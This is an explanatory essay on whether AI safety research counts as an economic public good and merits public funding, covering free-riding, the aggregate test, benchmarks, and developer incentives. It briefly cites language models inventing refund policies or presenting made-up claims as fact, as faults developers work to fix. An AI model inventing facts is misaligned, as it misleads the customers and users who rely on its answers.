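# When does something count as a public good, and does AI safety research qualify for public funding?

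## What economists mean by a public good

In economics, a public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person's use of the good leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable means that it is impossible or too expensive to keep non-payers from using it. National defence is the standard example. An army that deters an invasion protects every resident of the country, including those who would rather not have paid for it. Economists use the concept to explain why markets may supply too little of some valuable things, and it underlies one of the main arguments for funding them through taxes.

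AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems. It includes testing the systems for dangerous abilities, studying how they arrive at their outputs, and finding training methods and safeguards that keep them under human control. It also includes finding ways to stop people from using AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks.

### The two criteria

The economist Paul Samuelson gave non-rivalry its modern form in 1954, when he described what he called a collective consumption good, where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, with a Bruckner symphony, which both can enjoy in full.

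Richard Musgrave put exclusion at the centre of his *Theory of Public Finance* (1959). A good is non-excludable when people who haven't paid for it cannot, at reasonable cost, be kept from using it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, for example, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it. Excludability depends on technology and law as much as on the good itself. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. Radio was non-excludable when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology now lets broadcasters restrict access.

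Combining the two criteria gives four types of good:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: a sea fishery |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: national defence |

Few goods fit entirely into one category. A film screening becomes rival once every seat is taken. Margaret McKean lists an environmental sink, such as the capacity of air or water to absorb waste, as a public good at a given moment but a common-pool good over time, because waste dumped today uses up capacity that later users will want.

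Economists took a while to settle on this definition. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Musgrave with first using both criteria together, in a 1969 paper, and credits Musgrave and his wife Peggy with the first four-way table, in a 1973 textbook. Musgrave and Samuelson had earlier disagreed about which criterion mattered more. Musgrave thought the main problem was exclusion, because a seller who cannot turn away non-payers cannot collect any money. Samuelson answered that exclusion is often wrong even where it is possible. If an uncrowded road has a toll of 2, a driver who would have paid 1 stays at home and loses a benefit worth 1, and nobody else gains from her absence. By 1971 Musgrave had come to think that non-rivalry is the more basic feature where a good has both.

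Non-excludable goods and club goods raise different objections to leaving supply to the market. The supplier of a non-excludable good may never find a paying customer. The supplier of a club good can find customers, but the price excludes people whom the supplier could serve at no extra cost. Holcombe (1997), in *A Theory of the Theory of Public Goods*, weighs that loss against the information that prices provide. A broadcaster who charges for each programme learns which ones people value, and would lose that information by giving them all away. The argument for public funding is therefore weaker for a club good than for a non-excludable one.

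### Two everyday senses to set aside

In ordinary speech, a "public good" often means something the government supplies. The economist Mishan observed that, by this definition, every good in a thoroughly socialist state would be public. He preferred the term "collective good" because he thought the usual name had misled economists as well as beginners.

Governments supply many things that don't meet the economist's definition of a public good. Stephen Enke, an early critic of Samuelson, pointed to highways, hospitals and libraries, where one person's visit can mean worse service for the next. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson conceded that most government functions did not fit the definition. He said he had meant the pure public good as an extreme case, with real services falling somewhere between it and the pure private good. Private companies also supply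 public goods, as commercial radio stations have long done by broadcasting to anyone with a set and earning their money from advertisers.

The phrase can also mean whatever is good for the public, as when a politician appeals to "the public good", but economists use the term without judging a good's worth. Samuelson's two examples in 1955 were national defence and an outdoor circus, though Musgrave objected that a circus can sell tickets. Bread is a private good, even though it matters more to public welfare than any circus does. A good can also be public without everybody liking it. Everyone in a country, including pacifists, gets the level of defence that the country has chosen and cannot opt out.

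### Why neither of two people pays

Suppose that a radio station would cost 150 to set up, and that Bob and Sally could both listen to it. Each values it at 100. That figure is their willingness to pay, the most that either would give up to have the station. If both contribute, they split the cost and each comes out ahead by 100 − 75 = 25. If only one contributes, that person bears the whole cost and loses 50, while the other listens for nothing and gains 100. If neither contributes, there is no station and both get zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the four outcomes as follows:

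| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob −50, Sally 100 |
| **Bob does not** | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

If Sally contributes, Bob gets 25 by contributing and 100 by holding back. If she does not, he loses 50 by contributing and nothing by holding back. Either way he does better to hold back, and the same reasoning applies to Sally. So both hold back and get zero, although each would have gained 25 if both had contributed. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Bob is hoping to free-ride, which is economists' term for enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it.

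The result depends on the numbers. If the station had been worth 160 to Bob, he would have gained 10 by paying for it alone, so he would have done so even if Sally refused to contribute. The result also depends on both of them caring only about their own payoffs, and real people give voluntarily more often than that assumption implies.

### The aggregate test

The station is worth having because 100 + 100 exceeds 150. This is the aggregate test: a public good is worth supplying if everyone's willingness to pay, added up, exceeds its cost. For *n* people whose willingness to pay is *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and a good that costs *c*, the condition is

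*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ > *c*.

If the good is worth more to people in total than it costs, the cost can always be divided so that each person pays less than the good is worth to them, and everybody can gain. Any division that covers the cost must charge somebody more than the good is worth to them if the total is less than the cost.

Adding up what each person would pay makes sense only because a public good is non-rival. A train seat that costs 150 is not worth providing for two passengers who would each pay 100, because only one of them can sit in it.

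Many public goods can be provided in larger or smaller amounts, so the test applies to each addition. Suppose an extra hour of broadcasting costs 15, and Bob would pay 10 for it and Sally 8. The hour is worth adding, though neither would buy it alone. If they would pay only 8 and 7 for the next hour, the sum equals the cost and the station has reached its best size. Samuelson's 1954 paper stated this condition generally. For a public good, the sum of everyone's valuations of one more unit should equal the cost of that unit, whereas for a private good each buyer's own valuation should equal it.

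A project can pass the aggregate test and still leave somebody worse off. If Bob's valuation falls to 51, the total is 151 and the station is still worth building. But if he and Sally split the cost equally, each pays 75, so Bob loses 24 and Sally gains 25. A vote on equal shares would end in a tie, so votes and the aggregate test do not measure the same thing. Charging Bob 50.50 and Sally 99.50 would leave both slightly better off. But nobody can see their valuations directly, and once Bob knows that his bill will rise with the value he reports, he has a reason to report a low one.

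### Externalities

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. The usual negative example is factory smoke, and the usual positive one is a honey producer's bees, which pollinate the trees of a neighbour who may never buy any honey.

Public goods always have positive externalities, but not everything with positive externalities is a public good. If Bob pays for the radio station, Sally benefits from a deal between Bob and the builder in which she had no part. Pollination is at least partly rival, because a bee working in one orchard is not working in another, and orchard owners can bargain over it. Beekeepers and apple growers in Washington State have long written contracts for pollination. An educated population benefits people who never paid for anyone's schooling, but a university can refuse to teach an applicant, and a place on its engineering course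 remains a private good. To establish that something is a public good, one therefore has to show that its benefits are non-rival and that nobody can practicably charge for them, as well as that they spill over to outsiders.

### How the idea became an argument for taxation

The argument for funding public goods through taxes is older than the definition of the term. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the state has a duty to maintain public works that greatly benefit society but whose profits could never repay the individual or small group that built them. In 1848, John Stuart Mill tied the point to exclusion. He argued that no one would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless a compulsory levy funded them, because no one can make a passing ship pay a toll for using the light. The history of British lighthouses complicates this claim.

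Musgrave added, in a footnote to a 1939 paper, that when many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can cut his contribution without noticeably affecting the supply, but if everyone does so, the service shrinks. Samuelson then put the theory into mathematics, and in 1955 he acknowledged his debt to 75 years of Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writing. He concluded that neither the market nor voluntary payments to the state would bring a community to its best outcome, because people can conceal what a good is worth to them.

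A tax breaks the deadlock between Bob and Sally. If the law takes 75 from each and the station goes on air, each gains 25, and both have reason to welcome being compelled because neither risks paying alone. Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems to justify coercion solely by the wishes of the people coerced. The philosopher David Schmidtz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts its modest moral assumptions among its most attractive features.

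According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave already believed that the state had a positive role to play when he developed an argument that mid-century American economists would find convincing. This is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the classification leaves open

Showing that AI safety research is non-rival and non-excludable would be the first step in a case for public funding. The remaining steps are to show, in order, that the research would get too little funding without public money, that people value it at more than it costs, that it is fair to make taxpayers pay for it, and that government would spend the money well. The order matters because public money is unnecessary if private funders already pay for enough of the research, and a funding shortfall does no harm if the research costs more than it is worth.

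Private suppliers can provide plenty of a good even when it meets both criteria. Holcombe, a critic of state provision, gives broadcasting and computer software as examples. People can copy a program without depriving other users of it, and it is hard to stop them, yet selling programs made Bill Gates one of the richest people in the world. Software is a weaker example than Holcombe suggests, because copyright law let Gates's company exclude at least some people who didn't pay. Free-to-air radio is a stronger one, because broadcasters can't exclude listeners who don't pay.

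Suppose the station is worth only 60 each to Bob and Sally, its two listeners. It is still non-rival and non-excludable, and each would still like to free-ride on the other. But its combined value of 120 is less than its cost of 150, so taxing them to build it would make them worse off overall. If one values the station far more than the other, its total value may exceed its cost, yet the tax may still harm the person who values it less. Taxing that person would then need a further justification.

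Critics object most strongly to the step from market failure to government provision. Samuelson measured markets against an ideal outcome that only a planner with full knowledge of everyone's valuations could find. He acknowledged that the ideal solution "exists" and that the problem is how to find it, and Hammond notes that he offered no workable method. Real governments lack the planner's knowledge, and raising taxes has costs of its own. Holcombe concludes that the proper comparison is between actual markets and actual governments. He also makes the far more contentious claim that public goods theory survives because it suits the people who run governments, but his point about comparison doesn't depend on it. *Which Goods Should Be Public*, a chapter by James Buchanan on Econlib, likewise treats what a community should supply through politics as a further question, on which the theory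 of public goods should be "of some assistance".

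## Is AI safety research non-rival and non-excludable?

"AI safety research" covers papers, software, test questions, salaries and computer time, as well as the lower risk of disaster they are supposed to produce. Only some of these meet the economist's definition of a public good, so a funder has to classify what a particular grant would buy rather than the field as a whole.

### How to classify a proposal

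Whether AI safety research is non-rival and non-excludable depends on what exactly the money would pay for. A request to fund interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs, could mean hiring five researchers, releasing a program that anyone may run, or writing a confidential report for one company. These fall into different categories of goods.

An idea can be a public good even when the people and objects that embody it are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the steam engine. The idea of one is a public good, but any particular engine is rival and excludable. Similarly, a method for training safer AI systems is distinct from the researcher who knows it and the computer that runs it. Applicants usually need money for researchers and computers, but their argument for public funding depends on the method being a public good.

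Whether research is excludable depends on what it would cost to keep non-payers from using it, and whether law or secrecy would allow it. Its producers can exclude people with patents, copyright, contracts and passwords, or by not publishing.

Whether safety research passes the aggregate test also depends on whose benefit counts. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan is a public good there, but it does nothing for the Bronx. Suppose a safety method costs 50 million to develop and is worth 5 million to the company that finds it, 40 million to its home country as a whole, and 100 million to the world. The method is equally non-rival and non-excludable at every scale, but it passes the aggregate test only if people outside the home country count too. How countries should share the cost is a separate question.

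### Why knowledge is the standard hard case

Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: "he who lights his taper at mine receives light without darkening me". The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, quotes him to explain why knowledge is non-rival. A discovery may be expensive to make, but each further use costs next to nothing.

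Excludability is harder to judge. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, gives the classic account. Information is easy to copy, so without legal protection the first buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. The seller could instead use it privately, but productive use tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

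Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the inventor would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, the next inventor who is prompted to test chemically related metals, and everyone who benefits from what she finds. No workable law could identify everyone who owed him. Arrow concluded that basic research, whose results serve only as an input to further research, is especially unlikely to earn its producers a reward. He added that whenever an owner does manage to keep others out, people use the information less than they could at no extra cost, which is the same kind of loss that a toll causes on an uncrowded road.

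Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research often proves useful in many fields, and that its results should be open to all. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of this but admitted he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent a law of nature or a description of a natural phenomenon. In practice, the line between natural and man-made was blurry. Nearly a century earlier, an American court had decided that purified adrenaline was patentable because adrenaline never occurs pure in nature, and inventors later patented isolated genes by similar reasoning. The US Supreme Court narrowed the rule for naturally occurring DNA in 2013. Some patent holders used their rights to keep competing researchers out. The law can therefore make even basic knowledge excludable.

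Another objection is that published research is not really free to everyone who can download it. A paper on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is of little use to a reader who lacks training in machine learning or a large model to work on. The National Research Council replies that training is a fixed cost. Learning calculus may be expensive, but afterwards a person can use it any number of times without using it up. This establishes non-rivalry, but it doesn't show that everyone can benefit, because people who can't afford the training are shut out in practice.

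In an abstract quoted by Klein (2015), in *Kealey and Ricketts on Science as a Contribution Good*, Terence Kealey and Martin Ricketts model science as a "contribution good", from which contributors gain more than non-contributors do. Suppose that each of two laboratories can spend 75 on research. If both do, each gets knowledge worth 100, a net gain of 25. If only one does, it gets knowledge worth 40, a net loss of 35, while the other gains 10 from reading its papers. If neither does, neither gains anything. Each laboratory is therefore better off doing research only if the other does too. Under these assumptions, the obstacle is getting enough researchers started, rather than free-riding. Kealey and Ricketts call this the "critical mass" problem.

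This model may describe relations between AI laboratories quite well, but not the public's position. People who have never read a technical paper still benefit when a developer uses a method from one to prevent an accident. The need for skill limits who can apply the knowledge without reducing the number of people it protects.

### How law, custom and public money change the answer

The philosopher Steve Fuller argues in *If Science Is a Public Good, Why Do Scientists Own It?* (2020) that no knowledge is naturally a public good, so somebody has to make science one. He thinks twentieth-century science policy left it closer to a club good. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe one arrangement that makes knowledge public. Academic science gives credit for a discovery to whoever discloses it first, so researchers have a personal reason to publish. A company that makes the same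 discovery may well keep it as a trade secret.

The sociologist Michel Callon (1994) also denies that intrinsic properties make science a public good. He argues that science is a public good because it is a source of diversity and flexibility. That might be a good reason to fund science, but it uses "public good" in a different sense and does not help to decide who can be kept from using a result.

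Changes in the law can also make open material excludable. AI developers train models on text copied from the web. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar propose a public trust that would collect this material and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The text would remain non-rival, but for those developers it would become a club good. Exclusion would take some effort, since the trust would also have to verify that developers who joined were training only on its data.

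Public funding can affect whether a good is classified as public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boudewijn Bouckaert's suggestion that some goods may be public because government provides them, which reverses the usual account. If the state gives something away, nobody has a reason to invent a way of charging for it. Suppose a government institute tests AI systems and publishes every result at no charge. A private testing firm would struggle to find customers, and a later observer might conclude that such tests are non-excludable and need public money. To avoid this circular reasoning, the funder should ask whether anyone could charge for the service if the government withdrew. Somebody probably could charge for many kinds of testing, as financial auditors charge for audits. But nobody could limit protection from a worldwide catastrophe to those who pay, whatever the government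 did.

### Item by item

The table applies the procedure to things that people commonly ask for, or promise, under the heading of AI safety.

| What the money buys | Rival? | Excludable? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of a catastrophe | No | No | Public good |
| A published alignment method | No | No, unless patented | Public good |
| Published benchmark questions | Increasingly, as exposure wears them out | No | Public good at first, then closer to a common-pool good |
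| Benchmark questions kept private | Only slightly, if well guarded | Yes | Club good |
| Shared technical standards | No | No | Public good |
| One company's tuning of its own product | Mostly no | Yes | Club good, with some spillovers |
| Research results kept secret | No | Yes, while the secret lasts | Club good |
| Researchers and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A lower risk of catastrophe is the clearest public good on the list. Protecting one person from a runaway AI system leaves no less protection for her neighbour, and nobody could exclude her for failing to pay. How many people benefit depends on the danger. Preventing an AI-assisted attack on one country's power grid mainly benefits that country, while preventing human extinction benefits everyone. A shelter, by contrast, is a private good even if taxpayers built it, because it has limited room and can keep people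 out.

If a society will tolerate only a certain total amount of danger, each developer that takes a risk leaves less room for others to do the same. That makes the tolerance for danger rival, a common-pool good like a fishery, even though the protection that safety research provides is a public good.

Protection from AI also differs from the wealth that AI might create, which could be excludable. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, fears that a government in control of an AI far more capable than humans would keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies.

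A published alignment method is a public good, like any openly available scientific idea. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give as examples advances in interpretability and in robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under unusual or hostile conditions. They point out that intellectual property law may restrict such knowledge for a time, but that the knowledge eventually influences practice across the field, where free preprints and open-source code have long been normal. Those norms can change, so a funder who wants the method to stay public can make publication a condition of the grant.

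Benchmarks are harder to place. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI systems. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call a well-designed benchmark for the most advanced systems non-rival and non-excludable once it serves as a public standard, because one group's use of it does not prevent another's. Their own model, however, describes a good that wears out. In that model, the power of a question to tell the best systems apart is

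φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the capability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data, or how far developers have tuned their systems to it. A question of the right difficulty keeps its full power when *z* is 0 and half of it when *z* is 0.5. A question that every system can answer tells them apart hardly at all, even if it never leaked.

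The benchmark's validity, *B*, is the sum of these values, weighted by how much each question matters. The random error in a system's score has a variance of σ²/*B*², where σ² is a constant, so halving the validity quadruples the variance. Validity can fall quickly. For example, systems surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction.

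When systems outgrow a benchmark's questions, the questions become outdated, but nobody has used them up, so the benchmark is still non-rival. But if a developer trains on the questions, the test becomes less informative for everyone else, which makes it rival. A published benchmark therefore starts as a public good and drifts towards being a common-pool good.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions private while publishing everything about the procedure, including who wrote the questions and how the organisers check for leaks. They also want the organisers to be independent of the companies whose systems they test. The bank of questions then becomes a club good, but the published scores are still a public good.

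They also argue that sufficiently difficult questions require scarce experts. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 people from micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. These people tended to earn more on the platform than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that expert judgement on difficult tasks is scarce in that market. But micro1's business is supplying such experts, and the tasks were not limited to writing benchmarks.

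Technical standards become more useful as more people adopt them. The National Research Council's examples include screw threads and the diameter of optical fibre. A company that designs a standard for its whole industry and gives it away bears the full cost for a small share of the benefit. An agreed format for reporting accidents with AI systems would be comparable. Blomquist and colleagues find similar properties in agreed procedures for responding to such accidents, although the experts needed to carry them out are scarce.

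If a company stops its customer-service chatbot from inventing refund policies, the company gains, and so do its paying customers, whom it can exclude if they stop paying. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that product improvements also spill over to other firms, which can free-ride on them. This spillover is a positive externality, but it falls well short of making the whole project a public good. The answer would be different if the company were making the chatbot refuse to help build a biological weapon, because most of the potential victims are not its customers and it has no way to charge them for their safety. One team could do both kinds of work in the same week, so a grant would have to specify which one it covers.

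Secret results are non-rival but excludable, at least for a while. Secrets tend to leak, according to the National Research Council. When a company produces results nobody else can achieve, its rivals learn that a method exists, which brings them closer to finding it. Secrecy may also lead laboratories to repeat each other's work, and people often trust results less when they can't examine the methods behind them.

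Yet secret knowledge can benefit the public, since everyone is safer if a developer uses an undisclosed technique to keep its systems under control. According to a discussion of science policy from Harvard's Belfer Center, the main beneficiaries of research should pay for it, including a government whose security needs require secrecy. So public money can pay for secret safety work, but the justification has to be the protection it gives, because other researchers learn nothing from it.

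Researchers and computing power are private goods. An hour that a researcher or processor spends on one project is not available for another, and the owner of a computing cluster can refuse access. Blomquist and colleagues also classify computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as private goods. Governments can still justify funding them, because private goods can be used to supply a public good, as soldiers and fuel are used to supply national defence. But funding a computing centre "for safety" does not show that the centre's output will be a public good.

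### What the international statements call a public good

In 2024 several groups called AI safety, or something close to it, a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues, who come from research institutes in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, compared four of their documents and found that the groups had different things in mind:

| Document | What it treats as the public good |
|---|---|
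| Venice statement by Chinese and Western AI scientists (September) | Technical safety measures and ways of verifying them |
| Manhattan Declaration by 21 researchers and policy specialists (September) | Scientific understanding of AI |
| Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (July) | Shared knowledge and the capability to govern AI |
| Report of the UN's advisory body on AI (September) | Several things, including knowledge, standards and the capacity to develop AI |

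Blomquist and colleagues sort the possible public goods in AI safety into three layers. The technical layer is the safety and reliability of AI systems and the tools for testing them. The knowledge layer is what people understand about AI and how to govern it, and the institutional layer is governance frameworks and the organisations that apply them. They leave open whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or only a tool for producing safety, as medical knowledge is for public health. The distinction is useful because a tool for supplying a public good need not be a public good itself. A smokestack filter, for example, helps supply the public good of clean air but is not a public good.

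Their scheme helps with the first step of the procedure, naming the thing to be funded, but it is looser than the economist's definition. Under "development infrastructure", for example, they list as evidence of non-excludability that development resources are "openly accessible". This is a goal, since the owner of a computing centre can easily turn people away, and the same paper describes computing power as excludable. Opening such centres to poorer countries might be good policy, but a rule against excluding users does not make it impossible to exclude them.

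### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Making AI systems safer often requires more advanced techniques, which may also make the systems more capable, and this can bring new risks. For instance, a better understanding of how a model works internally could help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one.

Some researchers think that some safety work can be separated from capability work, such as tools for detecting harmful content, audits, procedures for responding to incidents, and ways of shutting a system down. They consider other work closely tied to capability work, including technical alignment research, improvements in reliability, and scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check on their own. Evaluations can fall into either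 group, depending on how much sophisticated AI reasoning they require, so the name of a research field is not enough to show whether its work can be separated from capability work. Some developers may also relabel ordinary capability work as safety.

This entanglement affects exclusion more than rivalry. If two countries learn how to make AI systems more reliable, neither one's use of the method leaves less of it for the other, though the country that learned it first loses its lead. Blomquist and colleagues say that competition between states may compromise the non-rivalry and non-excludability of specific safety measures, though not of safety itself. It would be more precise to say that the method remains non-rival but its owner now has a strong reason to keep it secret. If reliability helps a company win customers, the company has a similar reason for secrecy, and also a reason to pay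 for the research.

Once an entangled method is published, it is non-excludable, so nobody can stop a careless developer from using the part that adds capability and ignoring the part that adds safety. Blomquist and colleagues suggest releasing the sensitive details selectively or through trusted intermediaries, which would reduce the danger by turning the method into a club good. This would weaken the original argument for public funding because fewer people could use the results, but the public would still benefit if members of the club prevented accidents.

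### Total effort, the weakest contributor and the best contributor

Funding can affect two public goods very differently, depending on how individual contributions combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between public goods whose supply depends on everyone's total effort, on the weakest contributor, or on the best single contributor. Suppose three developers put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. The public's level of protection is 16 if it depends on total effort, 2 if it depends on the weakest contributor, and 9 if it depends on the best. Giving the third developer one more unit raises the total to 17 and the best to 10, but leaves the weakest at 2. The extra unit has to go to the first developer to improve protection that depends on the weakest contributor.

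Scott Barrett applied these categories to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?*, which Grace draws on. Limiting climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from there. Defending the Earth against an asteroid depends on the best single effort, since one successful deflection protects everyone. Barrett added two more categories, for goods that require countries not to do something and for goods that require them all to do the same thing.

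Discovering an alignment method depends on the best single contributor. Once one group finds a method that works and publishes it, a second discovery of the same method adds little. Grace puts the technical problem of controlling advanced AI in this category, and Blomquist and colleagues do the same with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Government still has reason to fund more than one team. Arrow argued that when nobody yet knows which line of research will succeed, it is better to start with a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in.

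Testing AI systems for faults depends more on total effort. Ten teams will examine more behaviours than one, although some will find the same faults. Blomquist and colleagues also put shared standards for safety assessment in this category, comparing them to the controls on ozone-destroying chemicals. They warn that developers might move to countries with lighter rules. If developers are free to choose where they work, however, the outcome depends on the weakest contributor, because the least demanding country can undo much of what the others achieve. A common format for accident reports fits neither category, because it only requires everyone to do the same thing. Once enough developers use it, the rest have good reason to join.

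The use of a safety method is a separate matter from its discovery. Imagine five developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. A new method would reduce each one's chance to 0.2%, and accidents at different developers are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then:

| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
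| None | 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% |
| Four | 1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 2.8% |
| All five | 1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1.0% |

In this example, each additional adopter helps, so protection doesn't depend entirely on the weakest developer. Still, a single holdout makes an accident almost three times as likely as under full adoption.

Protection against deliberate misuse comes closer to the pure case, in which the weakest contributor determines how safe everyone is. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try several AI systems and use the one with the poorest safeguards. If five systems are equally capable, strengthening the safeguards on only four may do almost nothing to stop him.

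Funding the discovery of a safety method is therefore not enough if the method protects people only when every developer adopts it. Anyone may be able to read about it, but using it may slow down a product or make it more expensive to run. A funder would need to know why the least careful developer would adopt it, and might protect people more by funding research that makes an existing method cheaper to use.

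Research grants are even less able to secure restraint between rival countries. In Barrett's scheme, agreements to hold back do not require countries to share costs, but they are hard to enforce. Grace fears that if governments led the development of AI, they would neglect safety in a race to build the most powerful system. She takes some hope from the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945. Companies now lead much of the development, so they would have to hold back too. Research could help by giving each side ways to verify that the others are keeping an agreement, and the scientists who met in Venice recommended setting up funds for this work.

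## Would AI safety research go short without public money?

A non-rival, non-excludable good is likely to get too little funding because people can free-ride on it, but these two criteria don't show how large the shortfall will be. The size depends on how much of the benefit goes to the most eager private funder and how many people give for reasons other than their own gain.

Suppose that a laboratory could run up to ten safety projects at a cost of 15 million each. The first is worth 100 million to the public as a whole, the second 90 million, and so on down to 10 million for the tenth. By the aggregate test, nine are worth running. Now suppose that one company receives a fixed share of the benefit of every project, and that everyone else free-rides. The company pays for a project only if its own share is worth more than 15 million:

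| Company's share of the benefit | Projects it pays for | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 |
| 40% | 7 | 2 |

The research is equally non-rival and non-excludable in every row, so to find out which row is closest to reality, a government needs evidence about what people pay for voluntarily.

### What people give when nobody makes them

Economists have tested free-riding in the laboratory many times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment. Ten students each receive €10 and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student ends up with €20. A student who keeps her €10 while the other nine give theirs ends up with €28. Each euro a student contributes returns only 20 cents to her, so if the students cared only about money, they would all give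 nothing and go home with €10.

In practice, total contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They decline when people play repeatedly, though never to zero, and are higher when players can talk face to face. Some of the decline may occur because players learn that they earn more by holding back. Some of it comes from people who stop giving when they see others holding back.

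These experiments don't show that AI safety research gets about half the money it should. The students knew that the pot would double, but nobody knows the return on a safety project. Social norms such as fairness tend to sustain giving better among neighbours than across the world, although larger groups have contributed more in some experiments. A typical game gives every player the same sum, whereas a billionaire can pay for a whole research programme alone.

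### Lighthouses

In 1974 the economist Ronald Coase challenged Mill's argument about lighthouses. He pointed out that British shipowners had often paid for lighthouses through light dues, charged in port at a rate per ton for each voyage. Although a lighthouse keeper cannot hide the light from one ship, a port can refuse a ship entry, so the dues tied payment for a public good (the light) to the use of a private one (the port).

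Scholars still dispute how private this arrangement was. Some lighthouses had private owners, but under rights from the Crown that set the dues and obliged ships to pay them. The legal scholar David Van Zandt argued in 1993 that the government therefore did much more than enforce ordinary property rights, which was roughly the role Coase had given it. A shipowner who objected had little more choice than a taxpayer, short of avoiding British ports. The lighthouse dues disprove Mill's claim that nobody could charge for lighthouses, but they don't show that a purely voluntary market would have lit the coast.

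AI developers can similarly tie the two kinds of good together by recovering the cost of safety research through the price of their products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that shows the weakness of this method. A shopping centre offers free parking and pays for it through the price of its goods. A competitor without a car park then opens next door and undercuts it, because its customers can park at the first centre. In the same way, a developer that copies published safety methods, or does without them, has lower costs than the one that paid for the research.

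### Does public money replace private money?

Even if private funders leave a gap, a public grant helps only as much as it raises total funding. Crowding out is the fall in private spending on a good when government starts to fund it. If it were complete, each public dollar would replace a private one. Most studies find little or no crowding out. In two studies of public radio, from 1989 and 1995, each dollar of government money reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. At those rates, a $10 million public grant would add between $8.1 million and $8.8 million to total funding.

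Public radio has many small donors, who may not notice a change in its government funding. AI safety depends on a few professional grantmakers who follow the field closely. If a government took over the funding of one kind of safety research, a grantmaker might move all its money for that research to another kind. Crowding out would then look severe in the first area, even though total spending on AI safety had risen by the full amount of the government grant.

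Public money can also attract private money. In one field experiment, callers pledged more to a radio station when it told them about another donor's generous gift. Something similar may have happened with the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the British government's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. It began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the total later passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have spent that money on similar research anyway.

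### What developers pay for themselves

Companies that build AI systems have several reasons to make them safer at their own expense. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines them in detail. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the paper.

Customers give companies their most dependable reason to fund safety research. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented claims as fact, and this slows their adoption in fields such as finance. A company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Trout expects competition to produce considerable investment in fixing any fault that is frequent and annoys customers. Developers have likewise worked extensively on refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it makes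 their products better as well as safer.

Liability also gives companies a reason to protect people who are not their customers, because victims can sue. Reputation gives them another, and one company's accident can hurt its competitors too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other". They set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer owned by its policyholders now uses those inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but adds that it relies on a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

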